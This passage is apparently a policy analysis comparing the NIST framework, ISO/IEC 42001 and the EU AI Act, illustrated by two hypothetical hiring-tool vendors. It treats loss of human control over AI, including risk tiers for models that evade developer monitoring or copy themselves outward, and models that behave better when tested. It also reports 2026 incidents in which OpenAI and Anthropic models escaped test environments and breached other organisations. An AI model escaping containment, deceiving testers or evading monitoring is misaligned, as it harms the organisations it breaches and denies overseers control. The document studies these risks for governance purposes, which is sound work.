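1. Top management writes an AI policy. It must suit the organisation's purpose and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. It need not mention fairness.
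2. The organisation sets objectives, measurable where practicable. An annex suggests some, including fairness, safety, privacy and environmental impact, but none of them is compulsory.
3. It sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then assesses its risks and the possible consequences of its systems for individuals, groups and societies.
4. It works out which controls it needs and compares them with the 38 in Annex A, in case it has overlooked one. It records the outcome in a "statement of applicability", with a reason for each control that it includes or leaves out.
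5. Management approves the plan and accepts whatever risk remains.

The auditor checks that the organisation has taken these steps and follows its own documents, so a careless company will fail. The auditor can also reject a weak reason for leaving out a control, and the organisation's commitment to meet applicable requirements covers discrimination law, so certification does involve some substantive checks.

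The statement of applicability comes from ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. The method works fairly well there, because a firm that chooses weak controls is usually among the victims when somebody steals its data. Weak controls against biased ranking usually harm the people being ranked instead of the firm.

### Two conforming companies

Suppose two companies, Linden and Harrow, sell ranking tools built on the same model. Both test it on the 200 applicants from the earlier example, where it picks 45% of one group and 24% of the other but makes errors at the same rate in both. Both follow the NIST framework and hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

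| Step | Linden | Harrow |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy (ISO) | Every group should have a similar chance of an interview | The tool should be equally accurate for every group |
| Risk tolerance (NIST, map) | The lower selection rate must be at least 90% of the higher one | Error rates may differ by at most five percentage points |
| Test result (NIST, measure) | 24 ÷ 45 = 53%, so the tool fails | Difference of zero, so the tool passes |
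| Decision (NIST, manage) | Hold the tool back and change it | Release it |
| Control A.8.3, a way for outsiders to report harm (ISO) | Included, with a form for applicants | Left out, because employers deal with applicants |

Linden and Harrow each sell a product that the other's policy would forbid, because of the conflict between selection rates and error rates described earlier. If Linden corrects its tool by picking enough people from the second group to reach its 90% threshold, it lets through at least 26% of the unqualified applicants in that group, compared with 10% in the first, and so fails Harrow's test. Picking fewer people from the first group instead also fails that test.

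An employer comparing the two certificates would see no difference. It could ask for the policies and the test results, but neither the NIST framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 requires the companies to publish them. A court could order the companies to disclose them, so a written tolerance is better than an unwritten one. If an applicant sues an employer that uses Harrow's tool, her lawyer will want to know why Harrow considered a ratio of 53% irrelevant.

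The law sets only a rough outer limit. In the United States, federal guidelines from 1978 treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, as a rule of thumb for enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal results alone, but private claimants can still bring them.

### What a crosswalk row leaves out

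A company that has done the work for one framework will want credit for it under another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists about a dozen tables for this purpose, which compare NIST's framework with guidance from Japan, Korea and Singapore and with several ISO standards. NIST did not write most of them, and the one for ISO/IEC 42001 comes from Microsoft, a company that both texts address. NIST reviews submissions against a few conditions but does not endorse the other text, and it warns that a listing does not mean that either text covers everything in the other. One condition is that the other text must be free to read online. NIST lists the 42001 table even though ISO sells that standard, so a small firm must buy a copy to check the matches.

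NIST's own draft table of January 2023 pairs "privacy-enhanced" with a permission to use more personal data. Two of its other rows appear below, without the column for the OECD's principles. Executive Order 13960 (2020) concerns the US government's own use of AI, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) is a non-binding Biden White House paper.

| NIST characteristic | Proposed AI Act | Executive Order 13960 | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
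|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable and interpretable | Explainable; interpretability | Understandable by experts, users and others, as appropriate | Notice and explanation; explainable |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Non-discrimination | Lawful and respectful of the nation's values; responsible | Protection from algorithmic discrimination; assessment of equity; accessibility |

The entries in the explainability row use similar words, but the explanations are for different people. In the NIST framework, explainability and interpretability help those who operate, oversee or use a system. Under the Blueprint, the person affected by a decision should learn that a system was involved and why it reached its result. The proposed AI Act used the word "explainable" in a recital about police use of AI, but none of its articles entitled anyone to an explanation of a decision. A company could therefore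 cite this row and satisfy the NIST column by training its recruiters, without explaining anything to a rejected applicant.

The table also predates the final AI Act. NIST published it as a "Draft for Comment" more than a year before legislators adopted Article 86, which creates a right to an explanation. A reader who relies on the table today would underestimate what EU law requires on explanation, which is the opposite of the usual error with crosswalks.

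In the fairness row, the European entry is narrower than the American one because non-discrimination protects people on particular grounds, while NIST's characteristic extends to disabled users, people without good internet access, and existing inequalities. The European entry has more force, though. An EU court can find that an employer has discriminated, whereas under the NIST framework the company itself decides when it has "managed" harmful bias. Harrow could use the row to argue that its work on bias already covers non-discrimination, but a court might disagree.

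Some exact matches between the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are unhelpful because both documents leave the same decision to the organisation. NIST recommends that organisations determine and document their risk tolerances, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk. A table can correctly pair these provisions, but a company must still decide how much risk to accept.

Delaram Golpayegani, Harshvardhan Pandit and Dave Lewis used a more careful method in *Comparison and Analysis of 3 Key AI Documents* (2023). They compared the activities called for in a draft of ISO/IEC 42001, the proposed AI Act and the expert group's assessment list, the 2020 checklist based on the Guidelines. They described these activities in a shared formal vocabulary and published the result as a machine-readable graph that others can extend. This avoids some of the errors above, because "explain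 the output to the operator" and "explain the decision to the applicant" are different activities even though both contain the word "explain". But the method is less suited to finding differences in standards of success, because Linden and Harrow perform the same activity when they test for bias, whatever result each counts as success. Since the paper appeared, legislators have rewritten the Act, ISO has finished its standard, and the assessment list has become less important.

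### The instruction to revise the framework

In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told the Department of Commerce, through NIST, to revise the framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST (2026) still listed the revision among its tasks in slides from March. The online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) carries a notice that a revised version is in progress. The agency's general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) and last edited on 30 September 2026, still links to the framework under its old name. Companies therefore still use the 2023 text, and crosswalks still cite it.

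The deletions might be few. The chapters on risk and trustworthiness and the tables for govern and map do not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change", though they mention harm to the environment and the planet. Diversity is more prominent, since one of the six categories under govern gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", and another passage recommends that the people who map a system's risks be demographically diverse. NIST also explains fairness in terms of "equality and equity".

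If NIST removes these passages, the framework will match the Guidelines' requirement on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness only on bias and discrimination, which is about as far as Article 10 of the AI Act goes. The effect on well-being depends on how broadly NIST reads "climate change". A narrow edit could leave in place the recommendation to assess AI's environmental impact, which is the framework's closest match to the Guidelines' environmental principle. Old crosswalks would not update automatically, so a company might keep claiming credit for a deleted passage.

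The White House could order this revision because an executive agency publishes the framework. The EU could remove fairness from Article 10 only by amending the Act, as it did with AI literacy, which requires a public vote of Parliament and the agreement of the member states.

### The missing harmonised standards

The AI Act also leaves many decisions open, but the legislators meant harmonised standards to settle a good part of them. The European Files, a policy magazine, lists the ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards in May 2023. Eight correspond to requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15, such as human oversight, logging and data quality. The other two are the provider's quality management and how to assess whether a system conforms to the Act. The request went to two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21,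 writes the drafts. General-purpose models have the Code of Practice instead.

The committee is well over a year late. Hilding and Fischer (2024) expected its standards in early 2025, in *European AI standardization and the AI Act*, a set of slides from the Danish standards body that runs the committee's secretariat. Most of the standards were still drafts at the end of that year, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee's work.

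| Subject | State in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Open for public comment until 22 January 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Public comment to start on 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Public comment to start on 11 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Draft due that month |
| Risk management | Experts working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points |
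| Cybersecurity | Undergoing a thorough rewrite after criticism from the Commission |
| Data sets; bias | Working drafts due in late 2025 or early 2026 |

By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the standards the Commission requested, the one on quality management. A company that follows a published standard is presumed to comply only after the Commission has cited that standard in the Official Journal.

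The order in which the drafts have advanced matters for the applicant. Engineers have written procedural standards, such as those for quality management, for decades, but the standards on data and bias, which might have told the software company what "appropriate" measures are, were among the furthest behind. According to ETUC, the bias standard will cover concepts, measures and requirements for dealing with bias, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If that phrase sets the scope of the main requirements, Harrow could specify that unequal selection rates are not unwanted, and the European standard would leave the decision to each organisation, as NIST and ISO do.

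Commission officials blamed the delay largely on a shortage of technical experts. The Commission first proposed starting the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were ready, but the 2026 amendment set fixed dates. The rules on hiring tools will therefore apply from December 2027 whether or not a standard on bias exists. Without one, the company must still comply with Article 10 and work out for itself how to do so.

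Under Article 41, the Commission can fall back on "common specifications", technical rules of its own that give the same presumption of compliance. According to Gornet, it may do so if the standards organisations refuse the request, miss the deadline, deliver something that does not fit the request, or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. She found only three cases in which the Commission had used such a power under any EU law, all for medical devices. The German standards bodies had wanted the provision removed from the Act.

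Gornet doubts that common specifications would be much better. The Commission would write them largely in private and in a hurry, since it must first wait for the standards to fail. Like CEN, it is also not a parliament. That last point seems too severe, because member states must approve common specifications and, unlike a standards committee, they answer to voters. The power to step in over fundamental rights may matter most as a threat, since it gives the committee a reason to include the hard parts.

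### Why the EU did not rely on ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 will not be the harmonised standard for the AI Act because, as ETUC reports, it does not cover all of the Act's requirements on quality management. The European committee wrote EN 18286 to cover them. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have been quicker, because it has existed since 2023 and the committee regularly adopts international standards, as CEN-CENELEC explains. In November 2025 the committee did put ISO/IEC 42001 to its members for adoption as a European standard.

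The Act and ISO/IEC 42001 have different purposes. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, including procedures for testing the AI system before and after development, monitoring it after sale, and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue objectives it has chosen, and lets it leave out a control if it can justify the omission. A certificate under the standard therefore cannot support a presumption that the company has met fixed duties towards other people. Risk under the Act also means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas an organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 can weigh those against risks to its own business.

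A company may then end up with two management systems, or one system and two audits. This is costly for a small firm, and it also suggests that the EU saw who sets the objectives as more than a formality.

### The people who write the standards

Since so much depends on the standards, it matters who sits on the committee. For *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024), Mélanie Gornet and Hélène Herman attended its meetings, collected data on participation and interviewed 16 of its experts. They report that the experts agree that the process is hard to understand, that too few people are available to work on AI, and that economic and geopolitical interests pervade the negotiations. Many of the experts were highly critical of the system.

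Experts from large companies usually worked in teams, because their employers could pay for it. Academics and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money to take part, and often grew frustrated. A representative of a disability organisation may have to follow the work on risk management, data, bias and oversight alone, while a large company sends someone to each.

The interviews also help to explain why the drafts stay vague. Most interviewees are technical specialists, and Gornet found that the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused them, while the Commission pressed them to deliver quickly. She fears that the main standard, the "AI trustworthiness framework", will largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements, which would match her finding that published fairness standards read like ethics charters. She proposes writing standards for particular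 uses. A committee working only on hiring could discuss whether selection rates belong in the instructions for use, a question that has no sensible answer for AI in general.

Sixteen people are a small part of a committee with more than 200 registered experts, and anonymous interviews are hard to check. But *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, gives a similar picture. It draws on public documents and interviews with more than ten people in the field, and accuses companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and Google of promoting permissive standards that could hollow out the Act. In a reply to the group, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry supplies most of the participants. It called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and pointed to the funding it offers to experts from universities, small firms and civil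 society.

The Commission's reply is reasonable for cybersecurity or logging, where the companies know most and few people dispute the aim, but much weaker for bias. Microsoft's engineers know no more than a trade union about how large a gap between groups an employer may tolerate, and the company has a stake in the answer. The public can comment on drafts through the national standards bodies but usually has to pay to read the finished texts. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, so that may change.

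### Colorado and Texas

Some American legislators have given the voluntary frameworks legal effect without waiting for new standards. Colorado's AI law of May 2024 required those who develop or use high-risk AI, including in hiring, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. An employer using such AI needed a risk management programme, and the law named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for judging whether that programme was reasonable. A company that met the law's duties was presumed to have taken reasonable care. A company that found and fixed a violation could defend itself by showing that it otherwise followed the latest NIST framework or an equivalent.

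Colorado's legislature postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026, while companies and the governor pressed for substantive changes. The 2024 text is therefore a better guide to how a legislature can use the frameworks than to a Colorado employer's current duties to job applicants.

Texas passed a much lighter law in 2025, effective 1 January 2026. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review is not liable if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI, a 2024 supplement to the framework, or with another recognised AI risk management framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify.

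Both states reward companies for how they manage risk, and Linden and Harrow both follow the frameworks. Colorado also imposed a separate duty to protect people from discrimination, so a court could still have asked whether Harrow's risk tolerance was reasonable. In Texas, Harrow would hardly need the defence, because liability there requires intent, which its 53% ratio does not prove.

The Texas legislators also tied the defence to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile. The profile names environmental impacts, harmful bias and the integrity of information among its twelve risks. These are close to the subjects the White House wants removed from the main framework. If NIST extends the revision to the profile, the conduct that protects a company in Texas will change without a vote in the Texas legislature.

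## Keeping advanced AI under human control

NIST's profile for generative AI does not include loss of human control over a model among its twelve risks. The Guidelines mention the possibility only in passing. The AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to deal with it, so on this subject the law goes further than the Guidelines that preceded it.

### The passage that the expert group cut

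The High-Level Expert Group on AI discussed loss of control in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which ended its chapter on principles with a list of "critical concerns". Four of them were about uses of AI that existed or seemed close: identifying people without their consent, systems that pass for human, the scoring of citizens, and autonomous weapons. The fifth was about AI that nobody had built, such as artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them) and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. The group explained in a footnote that a self-improving system "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because nothing would guarantee that it would keep its goals as it improved itself.

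The draft described these scenarios as speculative and perhaps very improbable. It recommended only keeping them in view, because the harm could be very high, and spending money to reduce the uncertainty. Even so, the group warned in the text that its members had found the passage "highly controversial" and asked the public for comments.

The final Guidelines keep one short paragraph, which recommends regular assessment of longer-term concerns. Examples of these concerns moved to a footnote, with a note that many people consider them unrealistic. The explanation of how a system could lose alignment with human values was cut. In *No red lines*, a news article based on interviews with members of the group, Klöver and Fanta slightly exaggerate when they write that the section disappeared completely.

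According to the article, the objections came from ethicists. Virginia Dignum, who works on responsible AI, and Luciano Floridi, the philosopher of "soft ethics", threatened to withdraw from the group if the concerns remained. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, had argued for including them. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström helped Metzinger prepare text that was left out of the final version. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) expressed disappointment.

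Klöver and Fanta do not give the reasons for Dignum's and Floridi's position, which was defensible in 2019, when each AI system did one kind of task and even the draft placed the dangers in the very distant future. But the cut left a gap in the Guidelines' requirement on human oversight, which assumes that people can intervene in a system when they want to. The Guidelines contain almost nothing about systems that evade intervention.

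### The red lines

Metzinger also objected to the removal of "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe under any circumstances. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining them. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI that operates in disguise. In an opinion piece for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, Metzinger also named AI that people can no longer understand and control.

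Klöver and Fanta report that industry representatives then pushed to delete the term from the whole document. Of the 52 members, 23 came from companies, three came from industry associations and four were ethics experts. That March, Metzinger (2019) told a European Parliament event that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". The document kept only an acknowledgement that some situations may have no ethically acceptable trade-off.

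This account comes from someone who lost the argument. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who was also in the group, gave a similar one. She held the industry association Digitaleurope chiefly responsible, and its head declined to comment. In extracts from his opinion piece in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the Guidelines a compromise of which he is "not proud" but also the best text in the world on the subject.

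Legislators later took up most of the subjects on the list, though seldom as absolute bans.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Prohibited where it leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages, for companies as well as authorities (Article 5) |
| Automated identification by facial recognition | Police may use it live in public places only in narrow cases; most other remote identification is high-risk |
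| AI in disguise | People must be able to learn that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) |
| Autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |
| AI that people can no longer understand and control | No prohibition; developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risk (Article 55) |

Metzinger wanted a prohibition, but the Act instead contains a duty to manage the risk of losing control. A ban would have been hard to apply because authorities could not easily determine when people can no longer control a system, and a strict reading of "understand" would have outlawed most large neural networks.

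### How control entered the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had made such models famous. Recital 110 of the final Act lists the systemic risks that these models could pose, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

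That phrase comes word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed at a summit in England in November 2023, a few weeks before negotiators settled the Act. The item on models that copy themselves follows a code of conduct the G7 governments published two days before the Declaration. So the concern that the expert group had reduced to a footnote came back through diplomacy between governments, many of them outside the EU, with no visible contribution from the Guidelines.

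The recital's new wording is narrower in one respect, since it refers to alignment with human *intent* where the 2018 draft referred to human *values*. A model that does exactly what a fraudster intends is aligned with human intent, but hardly with human values. The recital covers that case separately, as intentional misuse.

Like every recital, this one creates no duty, but here it explains a term that does. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above a threshold of training computation. The provider of such a model must:

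- evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from its development;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Article 55 doesn't mention control or alignment. Its duties depend on the meaning of "systemic risk", which the Act defines by a model's most advanced capabilities and their large-scale effects on, for example, public safety or society as a whole. Recital 110 makes it very hard for a provider to argue that loss of control is too speculative to count. Recital 27 lists the seven requirements, but there is no comparable article that it could help interpret.

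### What a signatory of the Code of Practice must do

The Code of Practice of July 2025 turns these four duties into procedures. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks for every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The causes it lists include deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and misalignment with human intent or values, which restores the word "values" that the recital left out.

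A developer planning a new model would go through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework with risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, rest mainly on what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. For loss of control, the lowest tier might be a model that cannot finish long tasks alone. The next might be one that can get around its developer's monitoring, and the highest one that can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there.
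2. It evaluates the model, with lighter tests at set points during development and full ones before release. Testers have to make a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities, because a half-hearted test makes any model look safe. Independent evaluators must usually take part as well.
3. It compares the results with the tiers, leaves a margin for error, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer may not simply carry on with development, release or use. It must first reduce the risk.
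4. It applies safeguards. Some change the model's behaviour through training, and others limit or monitor what users can do with it. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy, against outsiders, disloyal staff and the model itself.
5. It sends the AI Office the framework and, for each model, a report that explains why it considers the risk acceptable.
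6. It reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines. A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.
7. It assigns responsibility for each risk to named parts of the organisation.

The last step has drawn the most detailed commentary. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the code, distinguishes four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring those who own them, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. If the team that trains the model owns the risk of loss of control, a different group should monitor its work, another should check the system independently, and a board committee should oversee them all. Each group also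 needs enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company's AI safety group can hardly check a model if the product teams use all the chips. Signatories must also promote a healthy risk culture, which an authority will find much harder to verify.

Like the NIST framework, the Code lets each company decide how much risk it accepts. Two signatories could test equally capable models, place them in different tiers and reach opposite decisions about release, as Linden and Harrow did with their ranking tools. But signatories have somewhat less freedom than those two companies had. A signatory cannot decide that loss of control is irrelevant to its business, and it must show its reasoning to an authority that can demand more.

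The evaluations are the weakest part of these obligations. Few public benchmarks measure abilities relevant to loss of control, and good results are hard to interpret. Unlike a valve in a chemical plant, a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. Developers therefore need evidence beyond test scores, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

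### Counterparts in the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The NIST framework recommends that organisations have mechanisms for overriding or switching off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and people responsible for those mechanisms. It also lists the ability to shut a system down as a practical way to make AI safe. These measures resemble the stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act, but the framework does not address a system that works around them. The April 2024 draft of the generative AI profile came closer, mentioning misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems in its category on interaction between people and AI. NIST dropped both from the final version that July, so the American text, like the Guidelines, lost its closest reference to this problem during drafting.

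None of the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 addresses keeping advanced AI under human control. The nearest cover verification and the monitoring of systems in operation, and an annex lists the level of automation as a possible source of risk. A developer could include loss of control in its own risk assessment, but if it didn't, an auditor would have little basis in the standard for objecting. A separate 2024 ISO/IEC specification covers the controllability of automated AI systems, but certification under 42001 does not depend on it.

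### The limits of the Code and of Article 55

Providers do not have to sign the Code, but those that refuse must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Signing is therefore partly a matter of convenience. It gives less legal protection than a harmonised standard would. The European Parliament's research service points out that only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The AI Office could in principle find that a company had followed the Code and still broken Article 55. This benefits the public, because paperwork alone would not settle whether a company had complied, but it also gives companies less reason to sign.

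Article 55 covers only the few developers whose models pass the threshold or that the Commission designates individually. The software company that builds its ranking tool on such a model has no duties under this article. The company could turn the tool into an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision, and let it search the web for candidates and write to them. The model's developer would have to consider in general how its model behaves with such tools. Article 14 would require the software company to make sure that a recruiter could stop the agent, but only from December 2027. An agent that books business trips would probably not be high-risk, so its maker would not have that duty.

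### Agents that left their test environments

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested the rules. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Both companies had signed the Code, and both disclosed the incidents themselves.

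The Code's category of cyberattacks clearly fits what happened. Whether the incidents also count as a loss of control under the Code depends on whether staff could still direct and stop the agents once they noticed. Either way, the containment the companies relied on had failed. This happened without a superintelligent system that rewrites its own goals, the scenario that had divided the expert group. The incidents suggest that by choosing between present harms and science fiction, the group left out the risks in between, which appeared within seven years.

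The EU AI Act's duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Since then, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures, restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider. The AI Office also has a channel for whistleblowers and, according to Fortune, was due to gain 38 more staff. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

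The Commission began by requesting information from AI companies, and by 26 August it had sent requests to more than 30 of them in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

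OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Virkkunen justified the enforcement by restating the principle that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had not publicly found any provider in breach of Article 55 or fined one.

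### Does the research exemption apply?

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development "prior to" a model's release from the Act. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which broke the story of the requests, treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

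Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. This exemption is unlikely to help a company that develops models to sell them. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that even researchers outside companies can fall under the Act if no exception applies.

The exemption in Article 2(8) has a sensible purpose. Developers need to find out what a model can do before releasing it, and the tests that reveal dangerous abilities are themselves dangerous. If every failed test could lead to a fine, companies might run fewer tests or keep quiet about the results. Discouraging disclosures like the two companies' would be a mistake.

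There are three ways around it for the Commission, none of them certain:

- The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another organisation's computers is no longer in a laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned these break-ins. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* finds the boundary between laboratory research and real-world use blurred even in health care, where most trials are deliberate.
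- Article 55 expressly includes systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. These words would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But an article that excludes testing outright is a stronger text than a recital.
- The duty may attach to the model's later release. If a company put the same model on the market, it had to assess the risks by then, including those that testing had revealed. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

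The last of these is the most promising, and it would be simpler still if the models were already on the market when the tests took place, because the exemption covers only the period before release. A fine would face another obstacle, because the Act's provision on fines for these providers did not apply until 2 August 2026, and the companies could object that the Commission was punishing them for conduct in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found a failure that continued after that date, such as a containment system that was still inadequate in September.

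The Code is broader than Article 2(8), since its signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But these promises are voluntary and cannot extend the reach of the law behind the Code. The hacked organisations' remedies lie mostly in national rules on damages. Criminal law on computer misuse generally punishes people who intend to gain access, so it fits poorly if no person intended to.

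The lawyers' reading would leave the largest gap around models that a company never releases. A developer could use its most capable model for years to write its software and run its experiments, give the model access to its computers, and argue throughout that this was research. Recital 97 would exclude only purely internal uses that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights, and it keeps models with systemic risk covered even then. Legislators could settle the point by adding those models to the sentence in Article 2(8) that takes real-world testing out of the research exemption.

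## Using the law as a target for how AI models behave

Closing the gap in the research exemption would oblige developers to manage the risks of models they keep for themselves, but it would not set rules for the models' behaviour, because the AI Act applies to people and companies. Developers shape a model's behaviour by training it, mostly towards specifications they write themselves, the judgements of human or AI raters, and test scores. The meaning a principle loses when it becomes law therefore affects a model mainly where the developer trains it towards the law or towards proof of compliance. Some researchers recommend training models towards parts of the law, and others have started to turn the AI Act into tests.

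### Legal alignment

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey attempts to design AI systems that operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. They divide the field into three pathways:

- The content of the law. The developer builds a system that follows the rules a human would have to follow in the same task. An agent that markets a product would make no fraudulent claims, and one that builds a website would respect copyright, whether or not those laws formally apply to software.
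- Methods of legal reasoning. Suppose a user asks an agent to unmask anonymous social media accounts, and its instructions say only "respect privacy". The agent would interpret the phrase as a judge might, by looking at similar earlier cases and at the purpose of the instruction.
- Legal structures. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, limits what a broker may do with a client's money and sometimes requires the broker to ask first. A developer could build the same limits into an assistant that makes payments.

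Proponents of using the law as a target argue mainly that it is more legitimate. Companies write the documents that shape their models, often with little outside scrutiny, and people who disagree with a company's choice of values had no say in it. Democratic legislatures settle such disagreements in public, through procedures that the losing side can accept. Courts then apply the rules to real disputes and give reasons, so the law contains far more worked cases than any company's document. The law also changes as society's views change.

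This argument is stronger for statutes than for the technical standards beneath them. Parliament voted on the AI Act, but a committee drawn mostly from industry is writing the standard on bias. A developer that trained a model to follow the finished standard could claim little more public consent than if it had written its own. Somebody also has to choose which law the model should follow. If a company in Toronto sells its ranking tool to an employer in Munich, and the employer rejects an applicant in Warsaw, the tool could follow the law of any of the three places. Kolt and colleagues list the options, including the law of the place where the servers are located, but leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide.

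Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound". The law does not address many moral questions and contains only a small part of what a community values, so a system that never broke a law could still behave badly. Strict obedience can also be wrong, since the law excuses some violations in an emergency, and some acts of civil disobedience were right. They therefore want legal alignment to complement other methods, much as soft ethics adds to what the law requires.

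Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a structure that gives the law this limited place. The developer trains the system for competence and treats accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints on how the system may pursue it. The system may not break the law even slightly to give a more useful answer, and if no answer meets all the constraints, it declines. The law can still conflict with honesty. For example, the EU's "right to be forgotten" requires search engines to leave out certain results about a person. Kazeev and Phan would let a system comply with a duty to omit information, preferably while disclosing the omission, but would not let it state a falsehood that a government demanded.

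Much less of an ethics principle is lost when a developer uses the law as a constraint on a model rather than as the whole goal. If the law is a constraint, the rest of the model's specification can still cover what the law leaves out. For example, marking down graduates of little-known universities may not break any discrimination law, but the developer can still tell the model not to do it. If the law is the whole goal, the model ends up with the same gaps as the law.

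### Rules for companies and rules of conduct

Kolt and colleagues distinguish legal alignment from regulating those who build and use AI. The distinction matters here because much of the law, including most of the AI Act, contains no rules that a model could follow.

| Rule | Who must obey it | What a model could follow in it |
|---|---|---|
| Examine training data for bias (AI Act, Article 10) | Provider | Nothing directly; the company may change the model by changing its data |
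| Quality management (Article 17) | Provider | Nothing |
| People must be able to learn that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Provider | "Tell the applicant that you are software" |
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | Anyone who sells or uses the system | "Do not deceive people into harmful decisions" |
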